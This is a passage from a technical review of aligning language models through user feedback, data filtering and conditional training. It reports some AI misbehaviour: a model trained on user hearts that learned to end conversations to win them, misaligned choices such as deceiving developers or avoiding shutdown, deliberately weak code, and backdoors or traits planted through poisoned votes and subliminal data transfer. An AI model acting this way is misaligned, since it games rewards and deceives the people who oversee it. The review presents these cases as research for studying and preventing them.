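| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 | 92.3% | 18.0 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 16.4 | 94.7% | 17.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 | 95.3% | 18.4 |
| CRINGE, full loop | 99.9% | 16.6 | 96.5% | 18.4 |

Reranking picks the best of several finished replies, so it fails when all of them are bad. The other methods change the replies the model generates.

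The 99.9% safety score is in some doubt because the classifier that scored the test also labelled the model's replies in the training loop. A single round of CRINGE, which scored 94.5%, uses only the original labels, so the later rise to 99.9% is the most doubtful part.

Adolphs and colleagues therefore scored the replies again with Perspective API, the toxicity rater that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. On the test prompts, 77.2% of the baseline's replies passed, compared with 93.8% after unlikelihood training, 97.5% after one round of CRINGE and 99.9% after the full loop, so the second round did help. But DIRECTOR scored 100.0%, so the test results give no evidence that CRINGE is safer. On the validation prompts, CRINGE led again, with 99.6% against DIRECTOR's 97.7%.

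Human judges also compared DIRECTOR with its baseline on 150 abusive prompts. They found 107 of DIRECTOR's replies safe, compared with 54 of the baseline's. They preferred DIRECTOR's reply 67 times and the baseline's 17 times, and the rest were ties.

A safe reply can still be a poor one. The CRINGE model answered one obscene prompt by apologizing and asking whether the other person had any pets. The safety classifier passes such a reply, and F1 doesn't capture the problem because it is measured on ConvAI2 conversations, which contain no abuse.

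### What kind of feedback helps most

Abuse and contradiction are narrow faults with clear labels. Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, studied the general case, in which people ask a chatbot for help and say how well it did. They had crowdworkers suggest about 1,100 tasks, such as finding healthy recipes or choosing gravel for a driveway. Crowdworkers then worked through these tasks with chatbots that could search the internet. The resulting dataset, FITS (Feedback for Interactive Talk & Search), has over 14,000 dialogues.

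The tester marked each reply good or bad. For a bad reply, the tester explained the problem in free text and chose its cause: a poor search query, poor use of the search results, or something else. Depending on the cause, the tester then wrote a better query, picked out the relevant passage, or wrote a better reply. Xu and colleagues call the feedback on individual steps modular. The conversation continued from the corrected version, so even conversations with a weak chatbot lasted long enough to collect more feedback.

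The researchers used the feedback to train two models with about 3 billion parameters each. BlenderBot 2 writes its reply directly from the search results, while SeeKeR first writes out the relevant knowledge and then the reply. New testers talked to the trained models and marked their replies.

| Training | BlenderBot 2, good replies | SeeKeR, good replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No feedback | 33.2% | 49.3% |
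| Binary labels, reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Binary labels, reward-based learning | 36.4% | not tested |
| Free-text comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Binary labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Written replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Module feedback | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Module feedback and binary labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

"Reward-based learning" here means fine-tuning on whichever of the model's replies a reward model scores highest.

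For BlenderBot 2, the kind of feedback mattered more than the algorithm. The three ways of using binary labels came within 1.7 points of one another, while written replies beat the best of them by 2.5 points and module feedback beat it by 4.2. The first round of training data had only about 6,600 written replies, compared with 38,500 binary labels. A correction shows what the model should have done, as well as that its reply failed. But each correction takes a tester longer than a label, and the study does not compare the methods at equal cost.

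The order is different for SeeKeR. Binary labels beat written replies with both algorithms tested, by 3.3 points with DIRECTOR. SeeKeR already gave good replies half the time, so it probably needed less help finding a good reply and more help choosing among the ones it could write. Module feedback still beat binary labels.

The two kinds of feedback also worked well together. On BlenderBot 2, DIRECTOR with binary labels alone added 4.6 points, module feedback alone added 8.8, and the combination added 13.8, so the two seem to correct different faults. On SeeKeR the gains overlapped more, at 6.2 and 7.4 separately and 9.8 together. Meta later reused the feedback for a model with 175 billion parameters.

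When Adolphs and colleagues trained BlenderBot 2 on the binary labels from FITS, most of CRINGE's advantage disappeared. Its F1 was 17.8, compared with 17.5 for unlikelihood, between 16.8 and 17.5 for versions of DIRECTOR, and 14.9 without feedback. A second round of training raised F1 on familiar topics from 17.5 to 18.0 but lowered it on new ones from 18.4 to 17.8, possibly because of overfitting. F1 is a crude measure, but these results give little reason to expect that a better loss on bad tokens will greatly improve general conversation.

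### Feedback from the public

Unlike the FITS testers, the people who used Meta's next chatbot were not paid to give careful answers. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a public deployment intended to collect data for later versions, which would be retrained in large batches instead of updated live. Adults in the United States could talk to the 175-billion-parameter model on a website and mark its replies with a thumbs up or down. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,000 of these conversations and used them to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x.

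Users reacted to fewer than 5% of the replies, with likes and dislikes about equally common. To check how reliable the reactions were, Xu and colleagues had three crowdworkers judge a sample of the replies.

| User's reaction | Replies that crowdworkers called good |
| --- | --- |
| Liked | 89.7% |
| No reaction | 82.5% |
| Disliked, other reason | 70.5% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 53.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 45.8% |
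| Disliked as off topic | 38.4% |

Most replies are good, so a like adds little information. A dislike is stronger evidence, but users also dislike many acceptable replies, and a loss that treats every disliked reply as bad will penalise those too.

Label quality also affected the reward models. A model trained on 94,000 user reactions matched crowdworkers' verdicts on new replies 80.7% of the time, while one trained on 23,000 crowdworker labels matched them 88.8% of the time. Adding the user reactions to the crowdworker labels, after some cleaning, raised that only to 89.2%. The test favours the crowdworker labels, because crowdworkers' judgement defines the right answer.

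### Malicious raters

Some users give false labels on purpose. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) simulated the effect in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a safety classifier on 200 sentences, about ten from each user. With honest users, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the users were "trolls" who flipped 80% of their labels, it rose to 31%. Removing exactly the false labels, which is possible only in a simulation, lowered it to 8%.

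The defences use cross-validation. The researchers split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. Dropping every label that disagreed with the prediction reduced the error to 19%. Because trolls tend to offend repeatedly, it worked better to drop all the data from users with many disagreements and then drop the remaining suspicious labels individually, which reduced the error to 12%. When all the users were honest, the same filter raised the error from 4% to 5% because it removed some correct labels.

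The combined filter failed against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who submit only abuse in disguised wording and always mark it as safe. The error was 28% with the filter and 21% without a defence. This may be partly because the data contain no correctly labelled examples of such abuse, so nothing in them contradicts the trolls' labels.

Real users were less hostile in their ratings than in their conversations. About a quarter of the BlenderBot 3 conversations counted as adversarial because an automatic filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Even in these conversations, crowdworkers judged 80.9% of liked replies to be good, compared with 76.6% of replies without a reaction, so most of the likes were probably sincere. Filtering out suspicious users improved the reward model only from 80.7% to 82.0%.

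A low average rate of false ratings offers little protection against a determined attacker. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user's votes can plant false claims in a model trained on feedback with either DPO or the binary-label loss KTO.

### Training BlenderBot 3x

Before training the full model, Xu and colleagues compared ways of using the public data by testing them on a version with 3 billion parameters. They scored this version's replies with their best reward model and by F1 against expert replies.

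| Added training data | Good replies, by reward model | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| All the chatbot's replies, good or bad | 84.2% | 16.6 |
| Users' likes and dislikes, with CRINGE | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model fitted to users' reactions, with CRINGE | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Only replies that the best reward model called good | 90.3% | 16.6 |
| Good and bad replies by the best reward model, with CRINGE | 90.4% | 17.5 |
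| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The raw reactions were nearly useless as training labels. Training a reward model on the same reactions and using it to label every reply worked much better, because the model averages out individual mistakes and covers the 95% of replies that nobody rated. Used this way, CRINGE avoids reinforcement learning but still needs a reward model.

The bad replies added little in the first round of the table. Training on good replies alone gave 90.3%, and adding the bad ones with CRINGE gave 90.4%, although F1 rose by 0.8. Most of the gain came from selecting good text. In the last three rows, the same reward model chose the labels and did the scoring, so the second-round figure deserves the same caution as the 99.9% in the safety test.

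The full-sized BlenderBot 3 had a better test, in which crowdworkers judged 85.3% of its replies good before CRINGE training and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% after successive rounds. The share they found inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Between rounds, the researchers had to add hand-written rules to the reward model because it had failed to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation. Public users liked 3.47% of the new model's replies, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. They called slightly more of them nonsensical or repetitive, but these figures come from only 957 conversations.

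CRINGE worked badly when its only added safety data were unsafe replies marked as bad. The 3-billion-parameter model often became incoherent. Its score from the reward model dropped from 90.4% to 71.3%, while the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations rose only from 59.8% to 64.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had too few examples of what to say about a sensitive subject. CRINGE samples single tokens as alternatives, and these do not form a sensible reply.

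The researchers fixed this problem by pairing each unsafe context with a stock sentence that offered to change the subject. A single fixed sentence made 99.4% of replies in hostile conversations safe, but the model used it everywhere, and its score from the reward model fell to 39.7%. They then varied the sentence to mention the topic at hand, and used CRINGE to mark it as bad in harmless conversations. Safety rose to 99.6%, and the reward model score recovered to 90.4%. The bad examples helped because they taught the model when not to use a good reply it had already learned.

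### Hearts and follow-up messages

Later research has drawn feedback from what users already do. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's AI assistant. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. They fitted a reward model to a million replies with and without hearts, then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to score well on it and on separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. This is close to RLHF with a different source of labels, but any method that learns from the same reactions has to deal with what they found.

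In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions. The heart reward also lowered the scores of proper refusals, because users seldom give them hearts.

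Users say more in their next message than in a reaction, for example by repeating the question, pointing out an error or asking for a different format. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found such feedback in more than half of the later user messages in two public collections of chats. Most of it was negative. Praise was rare, and some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite the criticised replies in light of the complaints, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

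The measurement may be partly to blame. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, asked two models to revise faulty replies with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B and from 70% to 89% for the larger Gemini 3 Flash. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, they showed both revisions to an AI judge that had not seen the complaint. The judge preferred the corrected reply only 54% of the time for Qwen and 34% for Gemini. If the judge cannot detect the fault, the win rate will not reflect the improvement.

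The figures for real conversations are uncertain because the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed poorly with human annotators. On errors the researchers had planted, where agreement was good, fix rates rose from 43% to 78% and from 86% to 96%. In these experiments, the model could also see the complaint while revising, so the results show that complaints contain useful information, but not that a model trained on them will retain it.

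Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do train on follow-up messages, and without a reward model or any labels. They compute the probability of each token of the model's reply twice. The first value, p_i, is the token's probability when the model wrote the reply, and the second, q_i, is its probability with the user's next message added to the prompt. The training signal for the token is the difference of the logs:

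$$A_i = \log q_i - \log p_i$$

Training makes a token more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if A_i is negative. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no answer on whether water is wet, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that one word was enough. Given the objection, "YES" is still a good start but the words after it become improbable, so training penalises only those words. A thumbs down would have marked the whole reply as bad, including the correct answer. The method can therefore avoid penalising harmless words in bad replies, provided the model understands the complaint.

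Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 real conversations with replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qwen3-8B improved on all five benchmarks, though mostly by a point or two. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B gained more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts. The two Olmo 3 models gained less than two points on every benchmark.

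## Filtering the text a model is trained on

In the BlenderBot 3x experiments, most of the gain came from selecting good text to train on. Filtering relies on selection alone. Developers remove bad text from the data and then train with the ordinary likelihood loss. They can filter pretraining text, fine-tuning conversations or both. (Choosing the best of a model's own replies to imitate is a related method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning.)

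### Scores and thresholds

Developers first choose the unit of text to filter, such as a document, a turn of dialogue or a single token. A classifier gives each unit a score, for example the estimated probability that readers would find it toxic. Developers set a threshold, drop every unit that scores above it, and train on the rest. If the score measures quality instead, they drop every unit that scores below the threshold.

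Text removed by filtering contributes no gradient, so the model isn't trained to produce it. The model can still produce an insult, however, if the remaining text makes that insult probable. Unlikelihood training instead trains the model to assign a lower probability to the insult.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier scores 50 of the abusive comments above 0.8, 25 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 15 between 0.2 and 0.5. It also scores 10 harmless comments above 0.8, 40 between 0.5 and 0.8, and 150 between 0.2 and 0.5.

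| Drop scores above | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments lost | Abusive share of what remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 2.9% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 200 | 1.4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 15 more abusive comments but also 150 more harmless ones. Only a better classifier can improve this trade-off.

### Filtered chatbots

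In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook tested filtering on 400-million-parameter dialogue models pretrained on Reddit. One filter dropped every exchange in which a safety classifier flagged either the reply or what came before it, which left 70% of the data. Another dropped everything by authors with more than 12% of their posts flagged, which left 30%. A third version kept half of the flagged exchanges but replaced the replies with an offer to change the subject.

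| Pretraining data | Unsafe replies to Reddit messages | F1 on ConvAI2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | 15.9% | 15.3 |
| Without flagged authors | 11.1% | 15.7 |
| Without flagged exchanges | 5.8% | 15.4 |
| With replaced replies | 0.05% | 7.2 |

The author filter discarded more than twice as much data as the exchange filter and worked less well, apparently because many generally civil people are occasionally abusive. The model trained with replaced replies had a low F1 because it changed the subject far too often. Fine-tuning it on friendly conversations mixed with some of the replaced replies fixed this. Its F1 rose to 18.6, about the same as for the filtered models after fine-tuning, and only 0.2% of its replies were unsafe, compared with over 6% for the filtered models.

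These figures come from ordinary Reddit messages. Xu and colleagues expected filtered models to do worse with users trying to provoke them, because dialogue models often copy their input and a model trained without abusive text has no examples of how to answer it. They did not run their adversarial test on the filtered models, but results from a larger model provide some indication. Fine-tuning a 2.7-billion-parameter Reddit model on friendly conversations cut its unsafe replies to Reddit messages from 19.3% to 10.0%. In hostile conversations, however, its share of safe replies fell from 57.2% to 55.0%. Further fine-tuning with replaced replies raised this to 75.6%. Using a classifier to catch unsafe messages during the conversation, without changing the model, did better still, at 87.2%.

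*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model from Google that filtered its own training data, to find good dialogue as well as exclude bad dialogue. Crowdworkers first rated replies for safety and for whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. The developers then fine-tuned the model to predict these ratings as the next token after a conversation, a reply and the name of a quality. The model scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its pretraining data, and the 800,000 that passed became its fine-tuning data. The filter could be this strict because the model had already learned from the whole corpus, which held over 13 billion utterances.

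The share of safe replies rose from 88.0% for the unfiltered 137-billion-parameter model to 94.6% for the finished system, and the share of sensible replies rose from 80.2% to 92.8%. Growing the unfiltered model from 2 billion to 137 billion parameters had raised safety only from 84.8% to 88.0%. But the finished system also screened its replies at run time by writing several candidates, discarding those it predicted to be unsafe, and sending the one it ranked highest. Thoppilan and colleagues do not report the filtered data's effect without this step, so the filter's share of the improvement is unknown.

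### What toxicity filters cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured the effect of filtering alone. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on versions of C4 filtered at three thresholds of the Perspective toxicity score. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt. The last two columns show how often at least one of the 25 scored as toxic.

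| Drop scores above | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter removed 78% of C4, even though the corpus contained little plainly toxic text. Only 0.6% of its documents have a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. The score is meant as the probability that a text is toxic, so about 19 in 20 documents scoring near 0.05 should be harmless.

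Filtering raised the model's loss on ordinary web text to roughly that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of its size. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Screening the model's output at run time was again more effective than filtering its training text. When the unfiltered model made up to four attempts at each continuation and a separate classifier chose among them, its toxicity rates were 5% on harmless prompts and 31% on toxic ones. Combining this with the strictest training filter reduced them to 1% and 8%.

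The damage was also uneven, because toxicity classifiers tend to give high scores to harmless text that mentions minorities or uses African American English. If 40 of the harmless comments in the invented corpus are about gay people and the classifier scores 30 of them above 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 removes 75% of these comments but only 22% of all harmless comments. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering raised their models' loss more on text about actresses than on text about actors, more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American English than on other tweets. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) reports that the quality of generated text also deteriorates when the prompt is in African American English. It traces the problem to the labelled datasets, where the toxic label often coincides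 with that dialect or with a mention of a minority.

The classifier's errors also distort the evaluation. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. After strong detoxification, human raters judged most of the highest-scoring continuations harmless. A lower score for such a model may only mean that it avoids more of the subjects the classifier misjudges.

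### Why a model may need harmful text

Later experiments support the suspicion that a model cannot handle what it has never seen. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5 and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of those pages. They used Llama 3.1 to rewrite the pages rated 1 to 3. For example, a listing for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They used pages rated 4 or 5 as material for dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and for essays on why such requests are wrong.

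All the models then had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterward, they almost never complied with harmful requests. The researchers next fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and tested them again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeed |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
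| With refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral essays as well | 20.0% |

Filtering alone made the model five points less safe. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the missing examples of harmful text, although the filter also narrowed the range of subjects. The improvement came from the text they added. Llama, which wrote that text, had already been through safety training, so part of the gain may come from imitating it. They also tried tagging harmful pages. Like Safety Reflection Pretraining, this method labels harmful text instead of removing it.

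Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to the training data. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. More 4chan text made the models more toxic but also easier to correct by inference-time intervention. This technique finds directions in the network's internal activations that separate toxic from harmless text, then shifts the activations away from the toxic side as the model generates text. With intervention, toxicity first fell as the share of 4chan text grew and then rose again, so the least toxic model had been trained on some 4chan text but less than the maximum.

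The proposed explanation is geometric. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. If v_i is the unit vector for feature i, Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

At an entanglement of 0.8, shifting the activations by one unit along the toxicity direction also shifts them by 0.8 along some unrelated feature, which makes the text worse. At 0.3, the side effect is much smaller. In a toy network, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added data containing it. In the 1-billion-parameter models, simple classifiers applied to the activations detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when the model had trained on 4chan. Welbl and colleagues had found that such a classifier performed modestly worse after strict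 filtering.

This is an argument against removing all toxic text when developers plan to correct the model later. The argument applies less clearly to faults such as flattery or deception, which lack toxicity's distinctive vocabulary.

### Text about AI

A model may also pick up ideas about how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. They used lists of terms to filter out text about AI in general and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, which they replaced with repeats of other documents to keep the total constant. They trained two other models on unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well.

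The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, and the other questions had no matching documents.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
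| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Adding text is also more practical. Good examples introduced only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit, whereas removing text a model has already learned from requires retraining it from the start. Average performance on standard capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

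The difference persisted after later training. After SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the unfiltered one, a result that Tice and colleagues connect with the 4chan experiments. All these figures come from multiple-choice questions, and the synthetic documents explained why an AI would reject the wrong option in similar situations. The low rate on unmatched questions shows that the models learned more than particular answers, but the tests do not measure how they would act over a long task.

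### Removing single tokens

Dropping whole documents wastes the harmless parts of each one and can miss short harmful passages in the documents that remain. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore score individual tokens. With loss masking, the model reads a flagged token as context but is not trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model cannot read it.

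They tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving biology, as a stand-in for keeping out dangerous knowledge. Token filtering worsened predictions of medical text as much as document filtering did, but did less damage to biology. It also became more effective as models got larger. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

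Loss masking could also help teach a model good conduct. For example, a user might write "You're an idiot" and get the reply "Sorry, let me try again". The Facebook filter would have dropped both sentences, but if only the insult were masked, the model could learn to give the calm reply without learning to produce the insult.

The scaling result probably does not carry over to insults and flattery. A model cannot state a drug dosage it never learned, but it can form an insult from common words. When Xu and colleagues blocked lists of offensive words in their 2.7-billion-parameter model, its rate of unsafe replies to Reddit messages fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with another. Flattery is even harder to identify from individual tokens, because "Great idea!" is a fault only if the idea is bad.

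Rathi and Radford also found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than models trained without it. This seems to contradict the results on toxicity, but the tasks differ. A model can refuse all medical questions just by recognising the subject, while it needs some understanding of what is wrong with an abusive or loaded message to answer it well.

### Filtering fine-tuning chats

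Fine-tuning datasets are small enough for a language model to read closely. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a system that predicts which faults a dataset will cause before anyone trains on it. An AI auditor samples the data and reports suspicious patterns. A second step rates how strongly and how broadly these patterns push a model towards misconduct, and a small statistical model turns the ratings into a probability for each fault. A classifier then reads each conversation along with the forecast and removes any that show a predicted fault. The process repeats until the forecast falls to a normal level.

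They applied this to 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public fine-tuning collection that already passes OpenAI's content filter. The forecast-based filter kept 756 conversations, a plain classifier kept 891, and a third version contained a random half. They fine-tuned four models on each version and measured how much more often the models chose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast-based filter gave the smallest increase on all four models, tying with the plain classifier on one, and random halving gave the largest increase on three.

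Halving removes twice as much data as the forecast-based filter, so Chen and colleagues also deleted 244 conversations at random to match it. The table gives the increase in misaligned answers, in percentage points.

| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random deletion, same size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
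| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Random deletion doubled the figure for the smallest model and nearly halved it for GPT-4.1, so the filter's effect on the two larger models is too small to mean much. In another test, an AI auditor held conversations of up to 30 turns with GPT-4.1, and a judge scored them from 1 to 10 for worrying behaviour. The scores were 2.95 without a filter, 2.94 with the plain classifier and 2.91 with the forecast-based filter, which are statistically indistinguishable.

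There was probably little in UltraChat to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, the forecast-based filter cut the increase in misaligned answers by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and by 59% on Nemotron. Some faults were hard to find even when common. In another mixture, a quarter of the examples were coding answers that were deliberately worse than the model could write. The plain classifier caught 2% of these, and adding the forecast raised that to 21%.

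### What a filter cannot see

Better classifiers would help with deliberately weak code, since each example contains a fault they could detect. In other datasets, no single example has a fault. *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) describes a model fine-tuned on 90 biographical details that fit Adolf Hitler, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail was harmless and none identified him, but the model combined them and began to answer as Hitler, expressing harmful views on other subjects. A filter that scores one item at a time would pass all 90. A forecaster that reads the whole dataset has a better chance of detecting the pattern, though it would then have to select which harmless items to drop.

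Training on text written by another model can pass on that model's traits, even when the text shows no visible sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a plain number sequence, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the teacher's original model, on what remained. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned teachers passed on misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

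The effect depends on teacher and student sharing a starting point, and a short calculation shows why. Let both start from parameters θ₀, and let the teacher's training have moved it to θ₀ + Δ. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs on any input differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. If the student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ (absorbing a constant into η). The component of that change along Δ is proportional to

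$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The step therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, and usually moves it closer, whatever the text is about. The signal is in slight differences in how often the teacher outputs one number rather than another, so a filter that inspects the numbers one by one cannot detect it.

The trait usually did not transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Maini et al. and Tice et al. both trained new models on synthetic text from existing models, so transfer was unlikely in their experiments. Developers who train a model on text from a sibling or an earlier version face a greater risk of transfer, and need to check the behavior of the model that wrote the text as well as the text itself.

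## Labelling text instead of removing it

Conditional training keeps the text that a filter would remove, but labels it. Developers score each sentence of the training text, put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, and train the model on everything with the ordinary likelihood loss. When they use the model, they prompt it with the "good" tag. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with filtering, unlikelihood training and two other losses, and found it the best overall. The models tested were small, and experiments on larger ones support only part of the result.

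### How the tags work

Suppose a web page has three sentences and a classifier finds the second one insulting. The tagged passage is:

> GOOD The bus was late again. BAD The driver is an idiot. GOOD I got to work at ten.

Each tag is a new token in the model's vocabulary. If c^i is the tag of sentence x^i, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta\big(c^i, x^i \mid c^{<i}, x^{<i}\big)$$

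The loss covers the tags as well as the sentences, so the model learns to write both. Developers therefore block the bad tag during generation, because the model could otherwise produce it partway through a reply and continue with an insult.

Training still makes "The driver is an idiot" more probable, but mainly after a bad tag. The same parameters produce text after both tags, so whatever the model learns about grammar, facts or buses from the bad sentences is also available after the good tag. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes the result with Bayes' rule:

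$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \;\propto\; p(x)\; p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Suppose that after the first sentence people write an insult 30% of the time, a complaint about the timetable 50% of the time and a joke 20% of the time. The scorer labels 2% of the insults, 90% of the complaints and 95% of the jokes as good. After a good tag, the probabilities become 1% for an insult, 70% for a complaint and 29% for a joke, so complaints and jokes replace most of the insults.

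Korbak shows that if the reward is log p(good | x) and the KL penalty has weight β = 1, the optimal RLHF policy is the same conditional distribution that training on labelled text targets. Lowering β pushes an RLHF policy towards the highest-scoring replies. A model with two tags has no such setting, so it learns to produce typical good replies rather than the best ones.

The method depends on an accurate scorer, because scoring errors distort what the model writes after a good tag much as they distort the output of a model trained on filtered text. The model must also give the tag enough weight against the rest of the context, which is hard when a user's abuse makes an abusive answer likely. Tagging individual sentences probably helps, because the training text then includes sentences tagged as good that follow sentences tagged as bad. Korbak and colleagues found that this worked substantially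 better than tagging whole documents. The model also has to handle text without tags, so they left 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

### The 2023 comparison

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens each. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal data such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows PEP8, the language's style guide. A toxicity classifier called Detoxify, a detector of personal data and a style checker did all the scoring automatically. The "human preferences" in the paper's title therefore entered only indirectly, for instance through the labelled comments used to train Detoxify.

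The thresholds were strict. A sentence was labelled bad if it contained any detected personal data or had a toxicity score above 0.00056, and a line of code was labelled bad if it contained any detected style error.

Write ℓ_i for the ordinary likelihood loss on sentence i and R_i for its score, where higher is better. Filtering drops documents with a low average score and repeats the rest until the model has seen the same number of tokens:

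$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}} = \begin{cases} \sum_i \ell_i & \text{if the average } R_i \text{ exceeds } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The unlikelihood version applies ℓ_i to good sentences and the unlikelihood loss to every token of bad ones. Reward-weighted regression (RWR) keeps all the sentences but makes the better ones count for more:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}} = \sum_i e^{R_i/\beta}\,\ell_i$$

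Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) compares the score with a prediction V_ij, which a second output of the network makes at token j of sentence i. A sentence then gets extra weight for being better than expected:

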